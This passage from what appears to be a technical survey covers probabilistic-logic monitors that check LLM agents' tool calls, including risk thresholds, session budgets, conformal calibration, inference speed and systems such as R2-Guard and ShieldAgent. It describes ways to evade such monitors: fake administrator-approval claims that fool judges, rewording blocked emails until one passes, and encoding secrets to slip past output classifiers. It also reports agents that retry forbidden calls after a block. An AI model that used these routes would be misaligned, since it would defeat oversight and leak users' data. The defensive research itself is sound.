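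Both faults appeared in the side-channel tests by Solko-Breslin and colleagues. The deterministic monitor missed most violations at a risk threshold of 0.5. At 0.8, it caught all of them, but only 22.2% of the calls it blocked were violations.

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the simplest case of a rule that Ray derives, the monitor should block a call if the expected harm of allowing it is at least the expected harm of blocking it. If a missed violation is 49 times as bad as blocking a legitimate call, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. An operator may therefore want a much lower threshold for salary files than for meeting times, and would then need a separate query for each.

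### How risk adds up over a session

An agent that makes 50 calls in a session, each with an independent 2% risk of a violation, commits at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The expected number of violations per session is one, whether or not the risks are independent. Dependence only affects whether the violations are spread over many sessions or concentrated in a few.

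The probability of a violation depends more on the number of risky calls than on the length of the session. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts "safety-critical opportunities" instead of turns. If each opportunity carries a risk of at least ε, the probability of getting through *n* opportunities without a violation is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 200-turn conversation with two outgoing emails has only two opportunities to leak something by email.

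To keep the risk of a violation in a 50-call session below 5%, however the risks of the calls depend on each other, an operator could limit each call's risk to 0.1%. But that would block a call with a 1% risk even if the other 49 were harmless. A risk budget for the whole session is more flexible. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the system compares each step's estimated risk with the remaining budget. If the step would use less than what remains, it runs. If it would use exactly what remains, it runs and the session ends. If it would use more, the system returns to the state before the step, rules out that action and has the agent choose another.

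The operator may not know in advance how many calls a session will contain. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses an alpha-spending schedule, a statistical method for dividing a fixed error allowance among a series of decisions. For example, an operator could allow 2.5% for the first risky call, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each one after that. The total would then stay below 5% however long the session lasted.

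*FinHarness* (2026), which monitors finance agents, instead keeps a running score of the risk in the user's requests. Earlier risk normally fades by a factor of 0.7 per turn, unless one of three warning signs has appeared. This may help detect current trouble, but a fading score can't limit the probability of a violation over the whole session, because an early violation, such as a leaked file, still counts ten turns later.

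Simply adding up the risks of separate calls has the opposite fault, because it can count the same risk many times. Suppose an agent sends one file, which has a 2% probability of being secret, to a vendor in 50 separate emails. The sum is 100%, but the probability that anything secret got out is still 2%. ProbLog gets this right if the operator defines a violation for the session as a whole:

```
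session_violation :- executed(A), violation(A).
```

Before each call, the monitor adds it to the calls already executed and queries `session_violation`. All 50 emails refer to the same uncertain fact about the file, so the returned probability stays at 0.02. If a person checks the file and finds it harmless, the monitor can set that fact's probability to 0 and let the agent continue.

### The limit set by the judge's information

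A session budget is only useful if the monitor can distinguish violations from legitimate calls. Ray analyses how well a monitor can do this when it relies on a fallible judge, such as a classifier or a language model. The judge can miss a violation, or it can cause a false block by flagging a compliant call. Suppose it gives every call one of three scores:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant calls |
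|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

An operator who accepts missing 10% of violations should block calls with high and medium scores, which also blocks 30% of compliant calls. To miss only 5%, the monitor must also block a random half of the low-scoring calls, which raises the share of compliant calls blocked to 65%.

No rule based on these scores can do better. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For a given rate of misses, the best rule blocks the scores most over-represented among violations first, then the next most, until it reaches that rate. Ray's result covers any combination of judges and any program around them, as long as the information stays the same and blocking doesn't affect what happens later.

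This limits what probabilistic logic can contribute. If ProbLog receives only a judge's scores, it can at best make full use of them. Rounding each score first discards information, which can't improve the trade-off and may worsen it. The best achievable trade-off improves only if the monitor receives new information.

Provenance is a good candidate for a fact that the rules can treat as exact. Ray constructed 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge given only the call can't distinguish the two. When Ray also supplied the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs, but a model with 3 billion did so in only 15. A reference monitor that records provenance can put the source into the rules as an exact fact, so enforcing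 a rule about the source doesn't depend on a model taking it into account.

The information must also be about the right property. Even a perfectly calibrated probability for `tainted(A)` is a poor substitute for `authorised(A)`, because outside data can influence an action that the user authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. The agent has to look up her account number, so outside data influences the transfer, but the user still chose the recipient. In 24 cases of this type, the researchers moved a required detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. A score based on the influence of outside text moved towards "attack" in all 24, and on average it moved further than when they replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

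### What conformal calibration promises

The operator still has to choose a cut-off for the judge's score. Conformal calibration sets it using labelled examples, without assuming how the scores are distributed. Suppose the operator collects 99 calls that break the policy. The monitor then blocks every call that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of these.

If the examples and the next violation could have come in any order with equal probability, a condition called exchangeability, then the next violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cut-off in five of those places, so the monitor misses it with probability 5%.

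The 5% is an average over all the samples the operator might have collected. An unlucky sample gives a cut-off that is too high. With 99 examples, the true miss rate will be over 5% for about 44% of samples and over 8% for about 9%.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the rate of missed attacks stays below the limit with high probability over the calibration data. Its method searches for a prompt that meets this condition and lets through as many harmless requests as possible. In the example with 99 calls, an operator who wanted 95% confidence would have to use the second-lowest score as the cut-off instead of the fifth-lowest, which would block more legitimate calls.

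With too few example violations, the only way to guarantee the limit is to block every call. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples. For a session, Ray divides the limit by the number of calls, so a 5% limit over 20 calls allows 0.25% per call and requires at least 399 examples.

Ray tried this with 23 judges and 35 attack instructions from AgentDojo, using half the data for calibration. At a 5% target, the method blocked everything for every judge. At 10%, with Gemma-2-9B as the judge, it missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. Results were better on 60 hand-picked tool calls. At a 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3% of compliant calls, while a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%.

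Calibrating on complete sessions avoids dividing the target. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) takes this approach because a session can become risky through one severe step or several moderate ones. *G-CARB* (2026) calibrates on 492 AgentDojo sessions for each model. But the operator needs recordings of whole sessions that resemble future ones, and these are harder to collect than single calls.

A low average violation rate can also hide failures in the most important part of a tool call. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the arguments of tool calls separately. Outside text may legitimately influence an email's body but shouldn't influence its recipient. Targets such as recipients made up about 12% of the arguments in the paper's data, so a 1% limit on violations across all arguments could permit violations in about 8% of the targets. In one test with a 10% limit,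 the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, yet the monitor let through every target an attacker had changed.

The proposed remedy is a separate limit for each type of argument, but the types that most need a strict limit may have the least data. There were between 145 and 531 targets per model for calibration, enough to support a 1% limit. There were never more than 22 credentials, such as passwords, which is too few for any method of this kind to certify a 1% limit.

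### What the agent does after a block

Calibration on recorded data has a further weakness, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically as long as nothing is blocked. After a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. Recordings of unblocked sessions look the same for both agents, although the second needs more intervention.

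A small model shows why the monitor should keep a record of the proposals it blocks. The agent's first proposal gets a high score with probability 0.4 and a low score otherwise. High-scoring proposals are violations 80% of the time, and low-scoring ones 20% of the time. If the monitor blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second, which gets the same score whether the first scored high or low. But the second is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score, and 2% of the time if it had a low one.

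A monitor that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per session when the risk of a violation is kept at 5%. At the same risk, a monitor that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a fixed cut-off blocks 1.14. In a logic program, the monitor can record each block as a fact and use that fact in later rules.

Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo with a judge checking each call. Each row covers 949 sessions:

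| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. (The two judges used different cut-offs, so the table doesn't show that small judges are stricter.)

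In a separate run of 389 paired sessions, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and five succeeded only with it. In those five, blocking one call apparently led the agent into a different attack. This casts doubt on an assumption in the proof in *ToolChain-CRC* that changing the threshold in the safer direction never makes a session riskier.

The outcome of a block also depends on whether the block was correct. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard, a defence that checks whether the agent would still make a call if outside text had less influence. In sessions with conflicting instructions, it blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 cases the agent then did what the user wanted. It also blocked nine legitimate actions, and in all nine cases the agent failed to achieve the authorised result. *TACT-Bench* (2026) found similar failures with a defence that holds calls until steps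 such as confirmation are complete. In 101 harmless sessions, the defence left at least one authorised call unapproved, and 100 of those sessions failed.

Agents recover more often when the monitor explains why it blocked a call. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a blocked call or try other forbidden ones until they run out of attempts, and its monitor responds by suggesting a specific permitted call. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), explaining each denial reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised recoveries from 34 to 48. A probabilistic monitor could explain a denial by naming the fact that contributes most to the risk, so that the agent could remove or redact the file that the fact describes.

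But retries also give a fallible judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations, independently each time. An agent that rewords a forbidden email up to ten times will get it through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Asking for alternatives until one fits the budget, as *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* does, also favours actions whose risk the monitor underestimates. The monitor can reduce this problem by classifying each source file once and storing the result, because rewording the email then doesn't produce a new estimate.

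### When someone chooses the input

The errors considered so far are accidental, but an attacker can look for inputs on which the classifier fails. The failure rate measured on ordinary files may therefore be far lower than the rate on files an attacker writes.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the policy, the tools and the tools' failure rates, but can't make a tool fail more often. They say this assumption could be justified if the classifiers read only trusted sources or are robust to the changes an attacker can make. They leave it to others to establish whether either condition holds.

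The first justification works for some policies. If a classifier reads a salary file that only the payroll department can edit, a malicious email can't change the file's score. But the email can tell the agent to translate or encode the salaries before sending them, so a classifier that reads only the outgoing message would be scoring text that the attacker helped to design. Classifying the source and tracking where its data goes is safer, but this doesn't help when the question concerns the untrusted text itself, such as whether a vendor's document contains hidden instructions.

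Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to 35 attack instructions to test how easily an attacker can mislead a judge. With the cut-off still at 0.5, the miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B missed 23% of the attacks without the claim and 80% with it. The changes for the other three judges were not statistically significant, and for two of them, both Claude models, the miss rate fell.

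If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η at any cut-off, the guaranteed limit on the probability of violation in a session of *H* calls rises from δ to δ + *H*η. With a 5% target and 20 calls, an attack that adds five percentage points to the miss rate raises the limit to 105%, which guarantees nothing. The operator can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if η is below δ/*H*, here 0.25 percentage points. Testing known attacks can't establish that η is this small, because the next attack may be stronger.

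A probabilistic logic program has no built-in defence against such an attack. If a false claim of approval lowers `contains_personal_data` from 0.8 to 0.01, ProbLog computes its result correctly from the wrong probability. Rahman and colleagues tested their thresholds against attacks that adapt to the detector, and they held up well. But the researchers use the term "certificate" only when new data resembles the calibration data or after recalibration.

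### Can rules make classifiers harder to fool?

Rules can help if they connect several classifiers and the attacker can't fool all of them consistently. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested this with Markov logic in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. They trained 25 image classifiers, one for each of 18 types of primate and seven larger groups. The rules stated, for example, that every gorilla is a great ape and that nothing is both a great ape and a lesser ape.

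Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a gorilla so that one classifier labels it a siamang, which is a lesser ape. The great-ape classifier still labels it a great ape, and the rules make "siamang" less probable because the two labels contradict each other. The rules help much less if the attacker changes the first label to "orangutan", since gorillas and orangutans are both great apes.

The team measured certified robustness, the share of cases in which they could prove that no change up to a given size would make the answer wrong. These are the results for one training setting:

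| Largest change to the image | Classifiers attacked | With rules | Single model without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 76% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 20% |

The rules help less when more classifiers are attacked. The results without rules hardly depend on how many classifiers are attacked, presumably because the single model always is. The comparison therefore favors the rules when 90% of the other classifiers are untouched. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since for Markov logic in general it is at least as hard as computing the probabilities.

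Bo Li, a member of the team, later worked on R2-Guard, which links classifiers for unsafe text with weighted rules. However, the 2020 guarantees don't apply directly to text. They assume an attacker can make only limited changes to an image's pixels or a classifier's confidence, but one sentence added to a document can completely change how a language model reads it. The same sentence may fool every classifier that uses the document. Linking classifiers is more promising when they use different evidence, such as a file's contents, its folder and the department that created it.

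### Exact rules first

Attackers can manipulate a judge but not an exact fact from a trusted system, so several designs apply exact rules first. Ray's monitor checks spending caps, logins and revoked permissions exactly, and consults a calibrated judge only for semantic predicates. Before computing any combined score, *ClawSentry* (2026) rates a call as critical if it would use a highly dangerous tool on credentials or system files. It also rates simple reads of ordinary workspace files as low risk, unless there are signs of an injection or later evidence against them.

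ProbLog can express both layers in one program:

```
deny(A) :- external_send(A), stamped_secret(A).
deny(A) :- external_send(A), contains_personal_data(A).
```

If the file is stamped "secret", `deny(A)` has probability 1 and the monitor blocks the call at any threshold below 1, even if the classifier's estimate for personal data is low. Otherwise, that estimate determines the risk.

This protection disappears if a semantic predicate can remove a reason for denial:

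```
deny(A) :- refund(A), not manager_approved(A).
```

If a language model reads the chat and gives `manager_approved` a probability of 0.99, the risk is 0.01, and a monitor with a 2% threshold allows the refund. An attacker only has to write a convincing message. The safe arrangement lets semantic predicates add reasons to deny but never remove them, and takes approvals from a login system or a structured record. A simple program can check that a policy limits semantic predicates this way by looking for any that a rule negates, directly or through other rules. With this arrangement, the exact rules still apply in full even if an attacker fools every classifier.

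However, layers that check different things don't catch each other's failures. Bensalem and colleagues propose separate layers for whether a robot's plan follows the policy, whether its surroundings are suitable and whether its movements are safe. If each layer gives a 99% guarantee, the guarantee for all three together is only 97% in the worst case, because a failure in any layer is enough to cause harm.

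The safe arrangement, in which classifiers can only add denials, also loses much of the appeal of using probability because it can't make an overly strict policy, such as FORGE's taint policy, more permissive. If the monitor instead ignored unlikely influences, its protection against injected instructions would depend on estimates that the attacker's text might change.

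## Is inference fast enough to run before every tool call?

A reference monitor holds each tool call until its check finishes, so the agent waits for every check. Some published systems take 0.3 seconds per check and others take 30 seconds, which adds three seconds or five minutes, respectively, to a task with ten tool calls.

Checking a tool call can involve three kinds of work. The monitor instantiates the rules by replacing their variables with particular events, files or people. It adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the call breaks the policy. If the policy contains semantic predicates, a classifier or language model also has to judge them. In the published measurements, calls to language models take far longer than the logic.

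### Instantiating the rules

The scanning policy contained a rule with three variables:

```
influenced_by(E, F) :- depends_on(E, G), influenced_by(G, F).
```

A rule with three variables has 100³, or a million, instances in a session with 100 events, because each variable can stand for any event. With 1,000 events, it has a billion.

Most of these instances can never apply. Events depend only on earlier events, so E must come after G, and G after F. That leaves 161,700 instances even if every event depends on all the earlier ones. A Datalog engine builds only the instances whose conditions hold, so sparser dependencies reduce the number further. Markov logic rules out fewer instances, because a statement may be true even if it cannot be derived. It would have to keep an instance for each combination of a dependency and a possible F, which makes 495,000 in the same session.

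A narrower question saves much more. The rule above finds what influenced every event, but for a taint policy the monitor only needs to know what influenced the current call:

```
relevant(F) :- depends_on(current_call, F).
relevant(F) :- relevant(G), depends_on(G, F).
```

If the current call is the last of the 100 events, these two rules together have at most 4,950 instances. Some engines can do this kind of rewriting automatically, with a technique called magic sets. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes one such engine, which runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

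The order in which an engine combines a rule's conditions also affects its speed. For example, a rule might look for three agents who have all exchanged messages with one another. An engine that first lists every pair of exchanges with an agent in common may build a huge list, most of which the remaining condition rules out. In a test with three tables of 65,536 rows each, XLOG was about 28 times as fast when it applied all three conditions together. Dubrovin and colleagues designed the data to cause this problem and say such tests overstate the gain.

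### Why counting worlds is hard

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard because it can be used to count the solutions of any logical formula. If *n* independent facts each have probability 0.5, all 2ⁿ worlds are equally likely, so multiplying a formula's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of worlds in which it is true. A program that always computed such probabilities quickly could also quickly determine whether a formula has any solution, and nobody knows a fast general method even for that.

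In many policies, finding a violation is trivial: assume that every file is sensitive and every safeguard fails. Counting can still be hard. Suppose an operator forbids emails that combine customer data from two linked files, because together they could identify people:

```
deny(A) :- attached(A, F), attached(A, G), linked(F, G),
           customer_data(F), customer_data(G).
```

The links are known, but `customer_data` is uncertain. A world is safe if no two linked files both hold customer data. If the links can form any graph, counting the safe worlds is the same as counting the graph's independent sets, which is #P-hard.

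If the links form a chain, with each file linked only to its neighbours, the calculation is easy. Suppose there are 100 files, each with a 0.1 probability of holding customer data. A program can go through them in order and keep only two numbers, both for the case where no violation has occurred so far:

| File | Latest file has customer data | Latest file has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
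| 2 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.981 |

After 100 files the total is about 0.40, so the risk of a violation is 0.60. The program runs 100 short steps, although there are about 10³⁰ worlds.

This works because the earlier files affect the rest of the calculation only through the latest one. Treewidth measures, roughly, how many facts a program has to keep track of at once if it processes them in the best order. A chain has a treewidth of 1. Counting time grows in proportion to the number of facts, but it can double with each added unit of treewidth. Counting is therefore easy for a thousand facts in a chain, but may be impractical for a formula with a treewidth of 40.

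Compiled circuits achieve the same reduction in computation by sharing parts. The condition on the remaining files is the same after every history that ends with a clean file, so a decision diagram stores it once. The diagram for the chain of 100 files needs only about 200 nodes.

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives an easy case and a hard case for exact compilation. The easy case is adding two long numbers, where only the carry passes from one column to the next, and exact compilation handles many digits well. The hard case is a 9×9 Sudoku. It has only 81 cells, but 810 rules each require two cells to differ, and every cell appears in 20 of them. No existing compiler can turn these rules into a circuit of manageable size in reasonable time.

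Many provenance questions are probably closer to the addition example. An email that depends on 50 documents is free of taint only if all 50 are trusted, and if those facts are independent, the probability of that is just the product of their 50 probabilities. Policies about combinations of files, like the one above, are more likely to make inference slow.

### Compiling once

Compilation is often the slow part, so reusing a circuit can save a lot. Dubrovin and colleagues trained a network to read digits, using only the sums of pairs of digits as labels. The first pass through the data took 71.7 seconds, which included compiling and verifying the circuit. Later passes took 0.25 seconds, or 0.97 milliseconds per query. (XLOG processed the queries in batches, so a single query might take longer.)

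The advantage disappears if the engine has to compile for every query. On five small programs where XLOG compiled for every query, ProbLog2 running on an ordinary processor was 45 to 100 times as fast.

The chatbot monitor PL-Guard could compile its policy once, because only the probabilities change between requests. If an agent's provenance changes with every call, its monitor could keep a circuit for each existing file and combine the circuits when the agent merges files. Some compilers build large circuits from smaller ones this way, but the resulting circuit can grow exponentially with the number of circuits combined.

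### Shortcuts and what they give up

Sampling avoids counting. The monitor draws each uncertain fact at random, runs the ordinary Datalog rules, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a violation estimates the risk. With 10,000 samples and a true risk of 2%, the estimate will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the true value. With a true risk of 0.1%, only about ten samples will contain a violation, and the estimate could easily be 0.05% or 0.15%. An agent that retries a borderline call might get a lower estimate by chance, unless the monitor reuses the same random numbers.

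Solko-Breslin and colleagues used 10,000 samples for their Monte Carlo comparison but don't report how long it took. In its fastest test, FORGE handled about 24,000 deterministic decisions per second. If each sample took as long as one of those decisions, the whole estimate would take about 0.4 seconds.

In ProbLog, restricting the calculation to relevant rules doesn't change the result if there is no evidence to take into account, because facts that appear in no derivation of `deny` can't affect its probability. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does something similar with Markov logic. Its monitor groups rules by action, so a request to delete data triggers only the deletion rules. Omitting formulas can change the result in Markov logic, but ShieldAgent avoids this by deciding whether each condition is true before it applies the weights. However, if the automatic grouping puts a rule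 in the wrong group, the monitor won't apply it where it is needed.

Lifted inference treats interchangeable objects as a group. If all 100 files in the earlier example are linked to each other, the treewidth is 99, but only the number of files with customer data matters, since zero or one is safe and two or more are not. The probability of safety is 0.9¹⁰⁰ + (100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹), or about 0.0003. XLOG uses a related method for rules that count. In one example, it replaced 2¹⁷ (131,072) outcomes with a few hundred states and got the same answer. The method is less useful when each file has its own links and history, as files in an agent's session usually do.

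The semidefinite method, a convex relaxation, computes a safe upper bound instead of an exact answer. Its table of probabilities still grows quickly, from 465 numbers for 30 facts to 5,050 for 100 and 500,500 for 1,000.

Another approach compresses the circuits while combining them. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* does this with chains of small matrices called tensor trains, and got much closer to the true number of Sudoku boards than methods that treat overlapping rules as independent. The estimate can be too high or too low, although some versions limit the error. After heavy compression, some circuits gave nearly the right total but were poor at telling valid boards from invalid ones. A monitor could similarly get the average risk about right but misjudge particular calls.

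GPUs speed up the arithmetic but don't reduce the size of the problem. *DPNL* (2026) lists four recent systems that use them (KLAY, Lobster, Dolphin and DeepLog). DPNL itself instead explores assignments as needed and, where possible, avoids building every derivation. GPU memory is also limited. XLOG stops with an error when it runs out, and a monitor would then have to block the tool call.

### Measured times

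These measurements come from different tasks and hardware, so only large differences between the systems mean much:

| System | Time | Conditions | Language model calls included | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Median 0.19 ms at the monitor, 0.72 ms from the agent's side | 32 agents at once, airline tasks | No | Palumbo and colleagues |
| Semidefinite bound | Mean 221 ms (Intercode), 303 ms (ATBench), 1,927 ms (side channels) | 15-second limit, small graphs in the first two | No | Solko-Breslin and colleagues |
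| Praline | Mean 1,015 ms, 7,227 ms and 330 ms on the same tasks | As above | No | Solko-Breslin and colleagues |
| XLOG | Mean 0.97 ms | Circuit already compiled, queries in batches | No | Dubrovin and colleagues |
| PL-Guard | Mean 30.4 s, against 12.3 s for the bare model | One chatbot request, 16 predicates, one H100 GPU | Yes | Chatterji and colleagues |
| ShieldAgent | Mean 31.1 s and 33.8 s for two kinds of attack | One recorded agent run, 9.5 and 11.2 GPT-4o queries | Yes | Chen and colleagues |

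FORGE's 0.19 milliseconds cover evaluating the rules, updating the event graph and waiting in a queue. Palumbo and colleagues don't separate these, but the total is so small that the breakdown hardly matters. Much of the 0.72 milliseconds comes from the agent's own Python code and from communication with the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues give no times for rules that consult a language model, such as the one that checked whether a reply revealed why Alex was busy.

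The solver probably takes most of the time in both the semidefinite method and Praline, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues report only one average time per benchmark and don't separate out the time spent building the derivation graph. They generated the classifier scores at random, so the times exclude running the classifiers, which a real monitor would have to do. The 15-second limit also makes Praline look faster than it is, since some of its calculations would have run longer. On the side-channel tasks, which have larger graphs and known correlations, Praline was almost six times as fast as the semidefinite method.

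Model calls almost certainly take up most of ShieldAgent's running time. That time works out to 3.0 to 3.3 seconds per GPT-4o query, although it also includes smaller models and some generated code. In the same tests, a method that asked GPT-4o about each rule separately needed 27 to 32 queries and took 75 to 80 seconds, while a single query about the whole policy took 6.3 to 6.7 seconds. The probabilistic step takes very little time by comparison, because once ShieldAgent has marked each condition as true or false, it only compares two worlds, one with the action and one without.

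PL-Guard's time is harder to break down, because Chatterji and colleagues report only the total. PL-Guard generates an answer, checks it, and can then generate another. Two answers at 12.3 seconds each would account for 24.6 of the 30.4 seconds, leaving about six for judging 16 predicates and running ProbLog. Increasing the predicates from four to 24 raised the total from 25.9 to 32.5 seconds, or about a third of a second per predicate. An agent has already proposed the tool call, so a monitor wouldn't need to generate either answer, and its delay might be closer to six seconds than to 30. Chatterji and colleagues point out that the model could judge the predicates in a batch and process their shared text only once.

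Denying a tool call can slow the agent down even when the check itself is fast. On AgentDojo, with the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results, the average run took 5.9 seconds without FORGE, 7.7 seconds with the argument policy, and 10.2 seconds with the stricter taint policy. The checks take about a millisecond, which is too little to explain these differences, so the agent probably spent most of the extra time responding to blocked calls.

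### Making fewer model calls

Classifying each source file only once guards against repeated attempts and also saves time. If the monitor classifies a file when the agent first reads it, there is little delay when the agent later tries to send something. This doesn't help with text the agent has just written.

The monitor doesn't need to judge a predicate if the result can't change its decision. In the merged file example, suppose it already has the probability of 0.2 for `b.txt` and the redaction tool's failure rate of 0.1, but nobody has classified `a.txt`. The risk is 0.2 if `a.txt` is certainly clean and, assuming independence, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28 if it is certainly sensitive. The monitor can therefore allow the email without classifying `a.txt` if the threshold is 0.3, but it has to run the classifier if the threshold is 0.25.

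The same trick works for denials. If an exact rule already blocks the call, the monitor can skip every semantic predicate.

### Longer runs and several agents

Because FORGE links each message from the model to everything the model has received, the number of dependencies can grow with the square of the session's length. A session with 100 events can have up to 4,950 dependencies, and one with 1,000 events can have up to 499,500. FORGE's speed on short airline conversations therefore doesn't show how fast it would be after a day of coding.

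The speed of Soufflé, the Datalog engine on which FORGE's evaluator is based, gives a rough idea of how long a policy check could take. In tests by Dubrovin and colleagues, Soufflé took 0.51 seconds to count triangles in a graph with 150,000 connections and 3.77 seconds in one with 1.2 million, including startup time. A session of about 550 events could have 150,000 dependencies. FORGE's checks should be faster because evaluating a taint policy is simpler than counting triangles and FORGE keeps its engine running between checks.

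Palumbo and colleagues suggest incremental evaluation, in which the engine keeps its earlier conclusions and works out only what a new event adds. The engine would then label a new event as tainted or clean by checking the labels of the events that directly influenced it. The extra bookkeeping adds overhead, so this helps mainly in long sessions. A probabilistic monitor would have to store a formula for each event instead of a simple label, and these formulas can grow.

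The semidefinite method's running time grows more steeply with graph size. Its times for Intercode and ATBench were measured on very small graphs, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that it could be too slow on large ones. In that case, a monitor could ask a person to approve the call, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent requests would lead to approval fatigue. The monitor could also use a quick, loose upper bound, which is safe but blocks more legitimate calls.

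With several agents, the number of checks per second matters as well as the delay. FORGE made 24,000 decisions per second in a test that replayed recorded calls against a fixed event graph. If each agent made one call every five seconds, that rate would support 120,000 agents, though updating the graph would lower the number. A semidefinite solver that handled one call at a time, at 303 milliseconds each, could support about 16 agents.

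A slow check can also be out of date by the time it finishes. FORGE delays its verdict until its copy of the event graph includes everything that could have influenced the call. But during a 30-second check, another agent might edit the file that the call would send, and the verdict would then apply to an old version. Two agents could also each get approval for a call that uses up the last 1% of a shared risk budget. To prevent these errors, the monitor has to set aside a call's share of the budget before approving it, and repeat the check if a relevant file has changed.

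## What has been built and deployed, and how well does it work?

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their monitor with randomly generated probabilities. In R2-Guard, ShieldAgent and PL-Guard, real models supply the facts, and rules with weights or probabilities turn those facts into a verdict. Of these three, only ShieldAgent checks an agent's actions, while R2-Guard and PL-Guard check text.

Good results for a whole system don't show that its logic helps, because these systems also ask their models more questions than a simple filter would, and any improvement may come from the extra answers. An ablation that removes only the rules and keeps the models' answers can separate the two effects.

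### R2-Guard

Kang and Li designed R2-Guard in 2024 to filter a chatbot's text. It takes category scores from existing moderation tools, such as LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation service, and adjusts them with a Markov logic network. The network has direct rules that connect a category to the verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe") and indirect rules that connect categories to each other ("instructions for self-harm implies self-harm").

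R2-Guard groups related categories and processes one group at a time, carrying the updated probability of "unsafe" into the next. This took 6% of the time needed for the full calculation, which goes through every possible world, and was almost as accurate.

The weights can be learned without labelled text. In what Kang and Li call pseudo-learning, a program draws random scores for the categories and discards combinations that contradict the indirect rules. It labels each remaining combination "unsafe" if any category scores above 0.5, then fits the weights to these labels. This avoids the work of labelling text, but the weights can't reflect how often the categories occur together in real text.

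The main results use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher the better a filter's scores separate unsafe from safe text. A perfect filter reaches 1. Every row in this table uses the same classifiers:

| Rules added to the classifiers | Average over six test sets | TwinSafety only |
|---|---|---|
| None (highest category score) | 0.833 | 0.642 |
| 35 direct rules | 0.841 | 0.661 |
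| 17 indirect rules | 0.436 | 0.534 |
| All 52 rules | 0.882 | 0.780 |

This ablation does separate the effect of the rules from that of the classifiers, and it is the best evidence from any of these systems that the logic helps. The direct rules alone did little better than taking the highest score. The indirect rules are useless alone because they don't mention "unsafe", but they account for most of the gain when combined with the direct ones. They use the classifiers' scores to correct each other, for example when a text scores high for self-harm instructions but low for self-harm.

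Almost half of the average gain comes from one test set, TwinSafety, which Kang and Li wrote themselves. Its pairs of questions differ by only a few words, such as one asking for the chemical formula of cocaine and one asking where to find some. The rules raised the average over the other five sets from 0.871 to 0.902. None of the baselines is an ordinary classifier trained on the same category scores. Such a classifier might also have learned how the categories are related.

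R2-Guard also detected at least 97% of harmful prompts when attackers added strings of characters optimised to fool a filter, while using the highest category score alone detected between 66% and 81%. R2-Guard did much worse when attackers used a language model to rewrite the prompts. Against one such method, it detected about 37%, compared with 28% using the highest category score. Kang and Li point out that rewriting can make a request less harmful, for example by turning a gun into a water gun, so some of these misses may not be mistakes.

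Neither the attack tests nor the area under the curve shows how many harmless texts R2-Guard would block at the cut-off of 0.5 used in those tests. Every prompt in the attack tests was harmful, so a filter that flagged all text would have scored 100%. The area under the curve doesn't measure performance at any particular cut-off.

For agents, the larger limitation is that R2-Guard evaluates each text separately and can't express rules about time, such as requiring a security scan before publication.

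Some later filters put the reasoning inside the model instead of in separate rules. *GuardReasoner* (Liu et al., 2025) trained guard models to reason before giving a verdict. On 13 benchmarks, its model beat LlamaGuard 3 by an average of 21% in F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. *RSafe* (Zheng et al., 2025) also trained a model to reason about safety, and it generalised well to new categories of harm and new attacks. Such models can explain their verdicts in words, but unlike a rule, an explanation doesn't guarantee how the model will decide the next case.

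### ShieldAgent

Kang and Li then worked with Zhaorun Chen and other colleagues on ShieldAgent (2025), which applies weighted rules to the actions of agents that use websites.

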